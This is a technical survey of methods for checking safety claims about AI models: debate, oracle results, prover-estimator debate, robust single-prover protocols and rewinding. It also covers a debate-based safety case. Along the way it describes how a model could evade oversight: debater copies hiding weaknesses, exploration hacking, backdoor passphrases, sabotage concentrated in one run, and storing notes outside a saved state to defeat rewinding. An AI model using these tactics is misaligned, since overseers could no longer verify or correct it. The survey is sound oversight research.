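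A preprint from October 2026 claims to solve this problem faster than any previous general method. Root.cz's *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách* reports that Akshima, Kiltz and colleagues in Bochum give an expected time of

2^O(b / (log b)^(1/4))

for curves over a prime field with b-bit numbers. The attack builds on OpenAI's claimed counting algorithm. According to Root.cz, the preprint has not been peer-reviewed and states no cost for P-256, a widely used curve on which the usual attack takes about 2^128 operations. Nobody has publicly recovered a key with the method.

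Related claims followed within weeks. *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か*, by Satoru Kanno (菅野), the chief technology officer of a Japanese company, lists one by Kaarelson that uses Anthropic's counting method and one by Liu, Zhang and Ren, dated 24 November, that needs no random numbers. Kanno applied Liu and colleagues' method to P-256 and found that one step alone, which tries combinations one by one, would take far more work than the usual attack. He therefore sees no reason to lower the estimate of 2^128, although he doesn't rule out faster ways to do the counting. Liu and colleagues say that Lean has checked all their theorems, but Kanno found no public proof files to confirm this.

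PANDA uses the curve BN254, which has 254-bit numbers. Even if the constant hidden by the big-O notation were 1, the formula from Bochum would give about 2^151 operations, more than the 2^127 of the usual attack. The constant is probably much larger, since Dias and Lima found no guaranteed gain from OpenAI's counting method at any realistic size. BN254 is already weaker than its length suggests, because an attacker can transfer the problem to an ordinary finite field and solve it there in an estimated 2^100 or so operations. A large quantum computer would break all these curves.

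A practical version of the attack would let developers forge proofs in any argument that relies on elliptic curves for its soundness, including PANDA and zkLLM. The secret weights would still be hidden if the commitments contained proper random masks. The attack would not affect arguments whose commitments use only hash functions, or the interactive forms of sumcheck, GKR and the solver-based protocols.

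Lattice problems are another possible basis for commitments, and they too have faced claims of new attacks. Anthropic published one in November 2026 that would take more computation than known attacks on the current standards, according to *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026). Smart used ChatGPT to derive another from the same counting theorem as the Bochum attack, and explicitly does not claim that it is practical (*Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, 2026).

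No cryptographic assumption entirely removes the risk of forgery. A forged argument is short and easy to check, so finding one is a problem in NP. If P = NP, forging would take polynomial time for every succinct argument, but then anyone could also decide the safety claims directly in polynomial time. The more realistic danger is that a prover knows an unpublished attack. This is harder to rule out when the prover is a highly capable model, since AI models discovered the counting algorithms behind the new claims.

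## Debate between two models, with human judgement as a black box

Sumcheck, the solver-based protocols and the cryptographic proofs all need the property written as a formula or circuit. Nobody can write "the model never gives dangerous advice" that way, but a person who reads a single answer can often tell whether it is dangerous. Suppose a verifier can ask a person a limited number of such questions. The universal claim is then that the person would approve the model's answer to every prompt in a stated set. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate for questions like this, with two models arguing against each other and a person judging. Debate works even if nobody can describe the judge mathematically, but it relies on an opponent able and willing to expose false claims.

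### Judgements at points that are not questions

Suppose four prompts are labelled 00, 01, 10 and 11. Let V(x₁, x₂) be 1 if the person would reject the model's answer to prompt x₁x₂ and 0 otherwise. All four answers are acceptable exactly when the four values of V sum to 0. Sumcheck can start as usual, with the prover sending polynomials and the verifier drawing the challenges 3 and 5. For the last check, the verifier needs V(3, 5), but no prompt has the label (3, 5).

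Some polynomial does agree with the person on all four prompts. The simplest one has degree 1 in each variable, and its value at (3, 5) is

8·V(0,0) − 10·V(0,1) − 12·V(1,0) + 15·V(1,1)

None of the weights is zero, so changing any one judgement changes the result, and the verifier has to ask about all four prompts. With 300-bit prompts, it would have to ask about 2^300 prompts. A verifier with a formula avoids this by substituting 3 and 5 into it.

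A prover that could predict the person perfectly might be able to give the correct value, but a dishonest prover would give whatever number makes the last check succeed.

### What an oracle rules out

An oracle is a simple model of a human judge treated as a black box, because everyone can query it and nobody can look inside. Sipser and Fortnow (1988), in *Are there interactive protocols for co-NP languages?*, constructed an oracle relative to which some coNP problems have no interactive proofs.

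Suppose an oracle answers "acceptable" for every string of 300 bits, and a verifier can ask it at most a million questions. Completeness requires that, with probability at least 2/3, the verifier accepts the claim that all the strings are acceptable. There are about 10^90 strings, so there is at least one that the verifier asks about with probability below 10^−84. If we change the oracle's answer for that string alone, the claim becomes false, but a prover who behaves exactly as before still gets it accepted with almost the same probability, because the verifier almost never asks about that string. Repeating this for every possible verifier, using strings of a different length each time, produces a single oracle that defeats them all.

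Chang, Chor and colleagues (1992), in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False*, proved the same result for almost every oracle that decides each answer by a coin flip. About half the strings are unacceptable under such an oracle, so they needed a different universal claim. They marked off 2^(n/2) blocks of n/2 strings each from the strings of length n, and considered the claim that no block is all "yes". For n = 20, each of the 1,024 blocks has ten strings and a 1 in 1,024 chance of being all "yes", so the claim is true about 37% of the time. Anyone can refute a false claim by naming an all-"yes" block, which takes ten queries to check, but confirming a true one means ruling out every block.

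Chang and colleagues show that, for large n, any verifier gets the claim wrong for at least a third of all oracles. The chance that it is right at i suitably spaced lengths is at most (2/3)^i, which goes to zero as i grows. There are only countably many verifiers, so with probability 1 a random oracle makes all of them fail. The result also holds for several provers who cannot communicate, so adding a second prover, as ResCertify does, would not solve the problem.

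The required gap between the acceptance probabilities for true and false claims is essential. Chang and colleagues also define a class called IPP, in which the verifier only has to accept true claims with probability above 1/2 and false ones with probability below 1/2. This class equals PSPACE for every oracle. If one prompt among 2^300 is bad, asking about a single random prompt finds it with probability 2^−300. That difference is enough to satisfy the looser definition, but a verifier would need about 2^300 repetitions to detect it.

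### Why oracles matter more for people than for formulas

Complexity theorists had drawn wrong conclusions from oracles before. Fortnow and Sipser's oracle led them to conjecture that some coNP problems have no interactive proof, and Fortnow helped disprove the conjecture in 1989. Charles Bennett and John Gill had suggested more generally that whatever holds for almost all oracles also holds without one. Shamir's theorem that IP = PSPACE contradicts this, because the equality fails for almost all oracles.

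In *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory*, Fortnow argues that the algebra explains the difference. The protocols evaluate polynomials at points outside 0 and 1, where an ordinary oracle is undefined. He shows that IP = PSPACE holds for oracles that include a suitable polynomial extension, however complicated the underlying function.

Because formulas provide that extension and people don't, an oracle is a poor guide to what a verifier can do with a formula but a much better guide to what it can do with a human judge. Some debate researchers have therefore adopted the rule of thumb that a theorem about interactive proofs helps with human supervision only if it relativises, meaning that it still holds when all parties can query the same arbitrary oracle.

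The rule has exceptions. If the verifier is a program or the property is formal, techniques such as sumcheck are available, and someone might find a way to use them with human judges. A theorem that relativises can also fail in practice, because models may have intuitions of their own that they cannot justify to anyone. The oracle represents judgements that people make but cannot spell out, so a second oracle is needed to represent the models' intuitions.

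### Why debate relativises

The problems in PSPACE are questions about who wins a game of limited length. Suppose a developer claims that some system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a conversation) makes the model answer every user message acceptably. There are two candidate prompts and three messages, and a person would judge the six answers like this:

| | Message 1 | Message 2 | Message 3 |
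|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt A | acceptable | unacceptable | acceptable |
| System prompt B | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable |

The debater who defends the claim picks a system prompt, then its opponent picks a message. The judge reads only the answer to that message under that prompt. The first debater wins by choosing B, because every answer under B is acceptable. If the answer to message 3 under B were also unacceptable, the opponent could win whichever prompt the first debater chose. With perfect play, the judge therefore reaches the right verdict by assessing only one of the six answers.

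Longer chains of "there exists" and "for all" add moves to the debate. One debater chooses the values after each "there exists", the other chooses the values after each "for all", and the judge checks the final position. This shows that debate can decide every problem in PSPACE. The argument doesn't depend on how the judge reaches a verdict, so it holds for any oracle, whereas Shamir's proof requires a formula.

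Barnes and Christiano extended debate in 2020 with cross-examination, in which a debater can question a copy of its opponent that doesn't remember the opponent's earlier answers. The copy can't adjust its answers to fit the earlier ones, and the same is true of the memoryless prover in ResCertify. With perfect play, such debates can decide every problem in NEXP, the class of problems whose true instances have certificates of up to exponential length, even though the judge sees only a few pieces of the certificate.

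### When the opponent names no input

Debating a universal claim requires only one move from the opponent. Suppose one debater claims that the model's answer to every prompt is acceptable. The opponent names a prompt, and the judge reads the model's answer. If the answer is unacceptable, the claim is false. That prompt is the short certificate of falsity that every false coNP claim has, and checking it requires one human judgement.

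If the opponent doesn't name a bad prompt, the judge accepts the claim. The theorem justifies this by assuming an opponent with unlimited computing power, who would find any bad prompt that exists, but a real opponent may miss one. Suppose a developer has trained a model to give dangerous advice whenever the prompt contains a secret 128-bit passphrase. An opponent who can only try passphrases would need about 2^127 attempts on average, so the judge would hear no objection and accept a false claim.

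The opponent's silence is stronger evidence for the claim when the opponent is better at finding violations. Suppose the judge initially gives the claim a 50% chance of being true. If the opponent would find an existing violation 90% of the time, its silence raises that chance to 91%. If the opponent would find one 10% of the time, its silence raises the chance to only 53%. Repeating the debate helps little if the same opponent fails for the same reason each time.

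Each debater must also try to win. Debate training rewards one model by exactly as much as it penalizes the other, so neither gains by helping the other. But the debaters may be copies of the same model, and if that model's goals favor hiding a weakness, both copies have a reason not to mention it.

Sumcheck needs no opponent, and its error bound holds against every prover, including one that knows the passphrase. But a true claim fails unless a capable prover does an enormous amount of work. In debate, a true claim succeeds even if its defender has done no work, and a capable opponent must object to stop a false one.

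### Counting with two provers

Two competing provers can also establish how many inputs violate a property. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026) study a verifier that can query a learned model but doesn't know how it works. Two provers help the verifier, and at least one of them is honest. One of the paper's tools, certifiable sum, adds up a black-box function over all 0/1 inputs, as sumcheck does for polynomials.

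One prover states the total and the totals for the two halves of the inputs. If the overall total is false, at least one of the halves must be false too, and the other prover points to it. They repeat this until a single input remains. Suppose that, of the eight inputs with three bits, only (1, 0, 1) is a violation, and a dishonest prover claims that there are none:

| Dishonest prover's claim | True counts | Honest prover's choice |
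|---|---|---|
| no violations with x₁ = 0 or x₁ = 1 | 0 and 1 | x₁ = 1 |
| none of those with x₂ = 0 or x₂ = 1 | 1 and 0 | x₂ = 0 |
| none of those with x₃ = 0 or x₃ = 1 | 0 and 1 | x₃ = 1 |

The verifier queries the function at (1, 0, 1), gets 1 instead of the claimed 0, and rejects the total. It then tests the other prover's total in the same way. If the function is a person's judgement on 300-bit prompts, two judgements are enough to establish exactly how many prompts lead to unacceptable answers. The method needs no random numbers and makes no errors, provided one prover is honest. But for checking a claim that the count is zero, it adds nothing to ordinary debate, where an honest opponent can immediately name a violating input if there is one.

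Canetti and colleagues use certifiable sum to decide which of two models is more accurate. Their example is software that predicts how proteins interact, where checking a single prediction can require making the proteins and imaging them with an electron microscope. Only inputs on which the models disagree can show which is more accurate, but these may be so rare that random sampling never finds one. The verifier therefore uses certifiable sum to count the disagreements, picks a random position in the list of disagreements, and asks the provers for the input at that position. If a prover names an input as the fourth disagreement, the verifier can use certifiable sum again to check that exactly three come before it.

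For models that are either right or wrong on each input, the verifier then picks the one with fewer errors on the sampled disagreements. With high probability, the chosen model's error rate is at most 1 + ε times the better model's. For ε = 0.1 and 99% confidence, the protocol takes tens of thousands of samples, however rare the disagreements are. For other measures of error, the factor is 3 + ε.

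The verifier can leave almost all the experiments to the provers. Both provers report every result, and when they first differ, the verifier runs that experiment itself. From then on it accepts results only from the prover that was right. Canetti and colleagues note that with one prover instead of two, comparable accuracy would require checking the truth for almost every possible input.

The honest prover may need exponential time. If it too can only query the models, it may have to try nearly every input to find where they disagree. Access to the models' code doesn't remove the problem. Suppose one model is perfect and the other fails on a single input. The protocol must choose a model whose error is at most some multiple of the better model's error, which here is zero, so it must choose the perfect model. Canetti and colleagues use this to show that efficient provers for the general task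 would make 3-SAT easy. They do give efficient provers for models that depend on only about log d known bits of a d-bit input.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

Most arguments about real questions have no fixed list of moves. In recursive debate, a debater splits its argument into smaller claims, the opponent disputes one of them, and they repeat this until the disagreement is small enough for the judge to settle. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that defends a large change to a program. Its opponent objects to one function, then to one library call in that function, until they disagree only about which version of the library the server uses. The judge can look up the version without understanding the program.

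In 2020 Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater exploits this method by splitting a false claim into many smaller ones. At least one of the smaller claims must be false, but neither debater can tell which.

Factoring is the standard example. The claim that a number x is prime is universal, because it means that no whole number between 1 and x divides x. An opponent can refute it without finding a divisor. If x is a prime greater than 2, then 2^(x−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by x. For x = 91, the remainder is 64, so 91 isn't prime, although the test doesn't produce the factors 7 and 13. The Miller–Rabin test, which refines this idea, is fast even for numbers with hundreds of digits, although finding their factors can be infeasible.

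A dishonest debater can therefore claim that x, a product of two huge primes, is prime. It divides the possible factors into ten intervals and claims that none contains a divisor of x. The opponent knows this is false but has to pick an interval at random. The dishonest debater then divides that interval into ten smaller ones, and so on. The probability that the opponent picks the interval containing the smaller factor in all ten rounds is about one in ten billion.

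An opponent could have the same difficulty with a safety claim. For example, it might have good evidence that a model contains a hidden passphrase but be unable to find the passphrase. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that obfuscated arguments also appeared without prompting in earlier debate experiments.

### Writing the whole argument down

In 2024 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed doubly-efficient debate, which avoids obfuscation by not splitting claims recursively. Suppose a procedure with T steps would settle a question, and some of the steps require a human judgement. One debater writes down the result of every step. The other repeats the procedure and points to a step that is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

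The theorem guarantees that an honest debater can win with work polynomial in T, even against a dishonest one with exponentially more computing power. In the basic case, where repeating a question always gives the same answer, the judge needs only a constant number of human judgements.

The dishonest debater in the factoring example would now have to write out the check for every possible factor, which it cannot do. But a debater with a true claim must also write out its checks in full. For a universal claim about 300-bit prompts, checking them one by one takes at least 2^300 steps. Doubly-efficient debate therefore helps only if there is a much shorter argument that people can judge. If the judge is an arbitrary oracle, no such argument exists, because any argument that leaves out even one prompt would look the same if the answer to that prompt were bad.

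### Letting the opponent be unsure

Brown-Cohen and colleagues next developed prover-estimator debate. The prover still splits its claim into smaller ones, but its opponent, the estimator, now assigns probabilities to the possible combinations of true and false answers instead of having to find the false claim. The prover then picks a smaller claim whose probability it considers wrong, says whether the probability is too high or too low, and splits that claim in the next round.

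In each round, the protocol compares the estimator's latest probability for a claim with the probability implied by its estimates for the smaller claims. In this zero-sum game, the prover gains if it correctly predicts which probability is higher and loses if it predicts wrongly. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the estimator's probabilities.

In the factoring example, the estimator can assume that exactly one of the ten intervals contains the smaller factor and that each is equally likely. It then gives each claim that an interval contains no factor a probability of 90%. Suppose the prover challenges one of these probabilities as too low, and a judge could check the claim immediately. The prover gains 0.1 if the interval has no factor and loses 0.9 if it has one. Since the prover has no information about where the factor is, it would be right nine times in ten on average and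 its expected gain is zero, so the estimator can withstand the challenge without locating the flaw.

This defence can also defeat true claims. Suppose x is prime, but a dishonest estimator insists that one of the ten intervals contains a factor. Its estimate for the whole claim is 0 instead of 1, yet its estimate that any given interval has no factor is 0.9, only 0.1 below the truth. Another round of splitting can reduce this error to 0.01, and after enough rounds the honest prover can point to only a tiny error in any one estimate.

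The protocol therefore works only for stable arguments. Suppose a conclusion depends on q smaller claims. The argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ·ε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a drug that two-thirds of all studies support. With twelve studies, eight are positive, and reversing two of those would produce a tie. If the two are chosen at random, each positive study changes with probability 1/4 but the majority disappears every time, so ρ is 4, and it stays 4 with a thousand studies.

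An argument that needs every smaller claim to be true is much less stable. With ten such claims, each can be wrong a different tenth of the time, so one is always wrong. In this case ρ is 10, the number of claims.

### What the theorem guarantees

For a debate with d rounds, the theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues has two parts:

- Completeness: an honest prover that knows the answer to every smaller claim and has a ρ-stable argument can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does.
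- Soundness: for every prover there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward below the fraction of questions it answers correctly, times 1/ρ^(d+1), plus a small error η.

The estimator in the second part takes a number of steps proportional to q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η², where n is the length of the question, and it may consult the prover's strategy at each step. This count is polynomial in n when q is constant, but it can be large. With q = 5, d = 3 and ρ = 4, an honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/256. Setting η to a tenth of that reward would require about 10^13·n steps, up to a constant factor.

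The proof constructs this estimator by gradient descent, a method that improves an answer in small steps. Each step requires knowing the true answers that debate is supposed to reveal, so training would have to find a good estimator another way.

The protocol rejects even a true claim if the prover lacks a stable argument for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as the safe choice, since the protocol can't distinguish such claims from obfuscated ones. An early version of the theorem was wrong because it defined stability by conditional probabilities. The July 2026 version uses the overall probability that each smaller answer is wrong, as above.

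Universal claims fit these conditions badly. The theorem covers questions for which both "yes" and "no" have proofs that a judge could check in polynomial time with enough human judgements. The claim that every answer is acceptable has such a proof when it is false, but none is known in general when it is true. One could still try to run the protocol by repeatedly dividing the set of prompts in half. Both halves must be safe, so ρ is 2, and for 300-bit prompts an honest prover's guaranteed reward would be 2^−301. Training would need on the order of 2^300 debates to detect that reward. The protocol is better suited to conclusions that rest on many overlapping pieces of evidence than to claims that a single input can refute.

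The guarantee is also an average over questions. If training reaches an equilibrium in which the estimator responds as well as possible to the prover's strategy, the prover should answer nearly all questions correctly. In the example with ρ = 4 and three rounds, guaranteeing at least 95% correct answers requires the prover to have a stable argument it fully understands for all but about one question in 25,600.

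### Experiments with human and model judges

Experiments have mostly tested much simpler debates. In a common design, the judge answers a multiple-choice question about a long story that only the debaters have read. Each debater argues for a different answer and can quote passages. Julian Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that people who judged debates between human experts were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when a single expert argued for an assigned answer. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any help, and model judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48%.

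In these experiments, the debaters know something that the judge doesn't. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, review the work up to 2024 and conclude that the benefit had not carried over to tasks where the judge has similar information to the debaters. They also note that most experiments drew on the same collection of stories and used short debates with little recursion.

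The results therefore provide little evidence about universal claims. An opponent who has read a story can find the passage that refutes a wrong answer because the story is only a few thousand words long, but nobody can search all prompts of 1,000 tokens. An experiment closer to the problem would give one model a rare, hidden fault and measure how often its opponent finds it, varying the fault's rarity and the opponent's strength.

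### What a safety case would have to assume

Buhl and colleagues set out what else must be true before a developer can rely on debate. They sketch a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting) for a model that does AI research inside a company. The model works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in a data centre without outside connections, and sends back a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. The main danger Buhl and colleagues consider is that the model sabotages the research, for example by faking results.

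The argument rests on four claims:

1. Training has taught the debaters to play close to the best possible strategy.
2. With such play, the model gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low during use, because debate and training continue.
4. Errors at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

The first claim would fail if a model deliberately avoided trying strategies that would earn it a high reward, so that training could not reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking. For example, an opponent might never look for certain violating inputs, and its failure to report any could easily be mistaken for evidence of safety. Buhl and colleagues propose several ways to detect this, such as training the opponent further while the other debater stays fixed and checking whether it starts to win more often. They do not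 yet know how to get a robust guarantee.

The second claim requires mostly correct human judgements and a protocol that resists obfuscated arguments. Random mistakes by judges should average out during training, but shared biases would not. A model that imitates human judges would replace them in most debates, so it must be accurate too. A dishonest debater could also use the same word in different senses in different parts of an argument, and a judge who sees only one part might not notice. Unlike cross-examination, prover-estimator debate does nothing to catch this.

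The fourth claim replaces the universal claim with a limit on how often the model misbehaves. Suppose 1% of its actions are bad, each run lasts 100 actions before a reset, and successful sabotage requires ten bad actions in a run. If bad actions occurred independently, sabotage would succeed in fewer than one run in ten million, or in 63% of runs if it required only one bad action. If the model were sabotaging deliberately, its bad actions would not be independent, because it could concentrate them in a single run.

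Buhl and colleagues said the argument fails in settings where one mistake can be catastrophic. Continued training corrects a model only after it has acted, and a low error rate doesn't rule out an input that causes such a mistake. They did not think existing techniques could support a strong safety case even in the setting where no single mistake would be catastrophic.

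## Checking one stronger model without a truthful opponent

Debate protects the judge only if one of the two models can and will expose the other's false claims. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) doubt that developers can count on this. They show that, for some procedures that rely on human judgement, a judge can question a single untrusted model instead. Their method can support a claim that few answers are bad, but it doesn't reduce the judge's work in checking a claim that no answer is bad.

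Suppose a model has written a contract with 1,000 passages. A fixed procedure has a legal expert label each passage "correct" or "incorrect", and approves the contract if at least 900 are labeled "correct". A developer who wants to use this verdict to train the model cannot pay an expert to read 1,000 passages every time. The model therefore acts as the prover. It works out how the expert would label every passage and claims that the procedure approves the contract. The verifier knows the procedure but can ask the expert to label only a few passages.

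In the theory, the expert is an oracle that both sides can query. The honest prover only has to run the procedure and do a polynomial amount of extra work, so it needs far less computation than the sumcheck prover for a universal claim.

### Procedures that no single prover can vouch for

For some procedures, the verifier has no shortcut. One example is a procedure that asks an oracle a million yes/no questions and reports whether the number of "yes" answers is odd. Changing any one answer changes the result, so a dishonest prover only has to lie about one question. A verifier who checks 1,000 of the questions at random with the oracle has a 0.1% chance of finding the lie. If the oracle decided each answer by a coin flip, the other answers contain no hint about the false one, so questioning the prover about them doesn't help.

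*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2025) proves the intuition that no succinct argument can cover every computation that queries a random oracle, even if the verifier may ask questions and the argument only has to stop provers with limited computing power. The oracle of Sipser and Fortnow ruled out interactive proofs for claims about exponentially many strings, and the new theorem also rules out short proofs about computations that the prover can easily carry out. Cryptography doesn't remove the obstacle, because a commitment stops the prover from changing its answers later but doesn't show that they match the expert's.

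### Procedures that tolerate wrong answers

The contract procedure is less fragile. If the expert would call only 700 passages correct, the prover has to give at least 200 false answers to get the contract approved. A verifier who asks the expert about 30 random passages has about a 0.8^30, or 0.12%, chance of missing all the false answers.

Chen and colleagues call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. They consider this a natural requirement for human judgement. People make mistakes, so a verdict that a few mistakes could overturn would mean little. For this contract, the verdict flips after 200 changes, so the procedure tolerates 199 and ε is 0.199.

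Their definition requires this tolerance for every input, and no fixed threshold can provide it. Changing one answer would be enough to get a contract with 899 correct passages approved. A guarantee for this procedure can therefore cover only contracts that are clearly good or clearly bad.

### Checking the answers and the questions

In the simplest version of the protocol, no question depends on the answer to another. Its main tool is an interactive proof of proximity, which Guy Rothblum, Salil Vadhan and Avi Wigderson introduced in 2013. It lets a verifier check a property of a long list while reading only a few entries. In exchange, it only has to reject lists that are far from valid, meaning that they differ from every valid list in more than a fraction ε of the entries. The protocol has three steps:

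1. The prover runs the procedure and keeps a list of all the questions and answers. It then gives a proof of proximity that these answers make the procedure approve. At the end of this exchange, the verifier knows which entries it wants to read.
2. The prover sends those entries. The verifier finishes the proof of proximity with them, puts each of the questions to the expert, and rejects if any answer differs.
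3. The prover shows, using the layer-by-layer GKR protocol, that the procedure really asks these questions at these positions.

Without the last step, the prover could replace an awkward question about passage 412 with an easy one about passage 3 and answer it truthfully.

The protocol doesn't require the prover to commit to its list, because the contract and the expert's judgement already determine the true list. If the procedure would reject the contract, robustness implies that the true list is far from every list that leads to approval. A proof-of-proximity verifier that reads the true entries will therefore almost certainly reject. The expert's answers and the GKR proof force even a dishonest prover to send the true entries.

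The number of questions for the expert is proportional to 1/ε, but the verifier's other work includes a term proportional to ε·ℓ·D, where ℓ is the number of questions in the procedure and D is the length of its longest chain of gates. A procedure that tolerates 10% wrong answers also tolerates 0.1%, so the verifier can choose a smaller ε, asking the expert more questions to reduce its other work. For a procedure with a million questions, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, ε = 0.1 means 10 questions for the expert and 100,000·D steps of other work, while ε = 0.001 means 1,000 questions and 1,000·D steps.

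### Questions that depend on earlier answers

A real reviewer might first ask which passages are ambiguous, then ask a different question about each ambiguous one. To check that a question in the second group is the right one, the verifier must know some answers from the first.

One could work backwards and use another proof of proximity to show that the later questions follow from the earlier answers, though such a proof allows a few false entries in the list of earlier answers. The final verdict is robust to these false entries, but one changed answer could alter many later questions. The prover could wait until it knows which entries the verifier will check and then choose whichever altered list suits it.

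Chen and colleagues prevent this with checksums, which the prover sends before the verifier asks anything. If the prover can alter at most one answer, two numbers are enough: the sum of the answers, and the sum of each answer multiplied by its position. For the answers 1, 0, 1, 1, the checksum is (3, 8). Changing one answer gives these results:

| Changed answer | New list | Checksum |
|---|---|---|
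| first | 0, 0, 1, 1 | (2, 7) |
| second | 1, 1, 1, 1 | (4, 10) |
| third | 1, 0, 0, 1 | (2, 5) |
| fourth | 1, 0, 1, 0 | (2, 4) |

No two lists share a checksum, so the prover's choice of checksum fixes the list. In general, 2ρ numbers distinguish all the lists with at most ρ altered entries. Every later proof must also show that its list matches the checksum. The prover may still start from a slightly false list, but it must then use that same list throughout. Robustness ensures that such a list doesn't change the verdict.

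If the questions form d levels, each depending on the answers to earlier levels, the verifier needs d proofs of proximity. The number of rounds, the number of questions for the expert and the verifier's other work all grow by a factor of about d.

A hash function removes this factor. The prover hashes its complete list of questions and answers, uses a succinct argument to show that the hashed list leads to approval, and reveals 2/ε random entries, which the verifier checks with the expert. If more than a fraction ε of the answers are false, all the checks pass with probability at most e^−2, or about 14%, and repeating the protocol quickly reduces this probability. The exchange takes a constant number of rounds, but a prover that can break the hash function can cheat.

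### When the judge is a polynomial

The other way around the impossibility theorem works even for fragile procedures, but it needs an oracle with algebraic structure. Suppose the oracle answers every question x with x² modulo 17, and the procedure asks about 3 and then about 5. The prover describes the questions by the polynomial

G(z) = 1 + 2z

which is 3 at z = 1 and 5 at z = 2. It describes the answers by

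F(z) = G(z)² = 1 + 4z + 4z²

which is 9 at z = 1 and 25, or 8, at z = 2. The prover commits to both polynomials and uses a succinct argument to show that the procedure approves when it receives these answers. The verifier then draws a random point, say 6, where G is 13 and F is 169, or 16. It asks the oracle about 13 and gets 13² = 16, which matches.

To change either answer, a prover must commit to a different F. That F agrees with the true one on at most two of the 17 points, so the check would probably detect the change. In a large field, Chen and colleagues need only this one oracle query, however many questions the procedure includes and however much depends on each answer.

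But the procedure never queries 13, so the oracle has to answer questions that have no meaning in the procedure. A human expert cannot answer them, for the same reason that nobody can judge the prompt with the label (3, 5). A database can in principle, because every table of answers extends to a polynomial. But the value at a random point generally depends on every entry, so someone the verifier trusts has to read the whole database to compute it. Chen and colleagues present the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could imitate. Nobody has shown that human judgement has this kind of structure.

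### Restoring the model to a saved state

A developer who supervises a model usually controls the machine it runs on, whereas a verifier in ordinary cryptography has no control over the prover's computer. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) use this control in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*. The developer saves the model's state, asks a question, restores the saved state and asks the next question. The model then answers the second question with no record of the first, like the memoryless prover in ResCertify.

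The prover runs the procedure and encodes a record of the entire run, including a claimed answer to every oracle question. It uses an error-correcting code, in which the encodings of any two different records differ in many places. The prover keeps this encoding instead of sending it, and the verifier then saves the prover's state. To read a symbol of the encoding, the verifier restores that state and requests the symbol. Each reply can depend only on the saved state and the current request, so the replies are as consistent as symbols read from a fixed text.

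The verifier uses these symbols to check that the encoding is close to the encoding of a valid run ending in the claimed output. It then picks about 1.8/ε of the procedure's questions at random, reads the recorded question and answer for each, and asks the oracle the same question. A dishonest prover can get through in three ways. The encoding may be far from that of any valid run and still pass (probability at most 1/12), the prover may misreport a recorded entry (at most 1/12), or the sample may contain none of the false answers (at most 1/6). The total is at most 1/3, and running the protocol 26 times lowers it below 2^−40.

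The table below compares the protocols for an input of length n. It omits constant and logarithmic factors and the overhead of reducing the error.

| Protocol | Questions for the oracle | Verifier's other work | Which provers it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent questions | 1/ε | εℓD + 1/ε + n | all |
| Questions in d levels | d/ε | d·(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | all |
| Hashed list | 1/ε | 1/ε + n | those that cannot break the hash |
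| Polynomial oracle | 1 | n | those that cannot break the commitment |
| Rewinding | 1/ε | 1/ε + n, after reading the procedure once | those the verifier can fully reset |

Rewinding has the low overhead of the hashed version, and its guarantee holds even against provers with unlimited computing power. Guan and colleagues cite the claimed refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and the elliptic-curve attack based on it, as reasons not to base supervision on cryptographic assumptions.

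The guarantee disappears if the model can store anything outside the saved state. A model that can write to a file could note each question before the verifier restores the saved state, read the note afterwards, and adjust its next answer. It could do the same with a network connection or a second running copy of itself. So a developer would have to cut the model off from many of the tools that make it useful, at least while questioning it. The saved state also has to include the source of the model's random choices. For a language model, each restore means copying a large amount of data, and the analysis doesn't count this copying.

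### The test on handwritten digits

Irving, Christiano and Amodei tested debate in 2018 with a judge that sees only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. Guan and colleagues trained a judge of the same design and used it as their oracle. This judge guesses the digit from six non-black pixels and is right for 59.4% of random selections. Their procedure shows the judge many such selections, called views, from one image and asks each time whether the digit is, for example, a 7. The procedure outputs "yes" if more than half of the judge's answers are "yes".

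They ran the protocol with an error probability below 2^−40 and varied the number of views from 2^8 to 2^26. The table gives medians over about 50 images, with the running times of the verifier and prover as multiples of the time it takes to run the procedure directly:

| Views | Queries by the verifier | Running the procedure directly | Verifier | Prover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2^8 | 76 | 0.064 µs | 6,976 × | 4,809 × |
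| 2^16 | 76 | 14.9 µs | 46.2 × | 117 × |
| 2^22 | 76 | 953 µs | 1.17 × | 60.9 × |
| 2^26 | 80 | 15.5 ms | 0.12 × | 58.8 × |

The number of queries hardly changes because it depends on the robustness, which stayed close to 0.3 throughout. At the largest size, the verifier asks the judge 80 questions instead of 67 million, but its running time falls only to about an eighth. This comparison understates the protocol's advantage because all the judge's answers were already in a table, and looking one up takes a fraction of a nanosecond. If a person needed a minute per answer, 80 answers would take an hour and twenty minutes, and 67 million would take 128 years.

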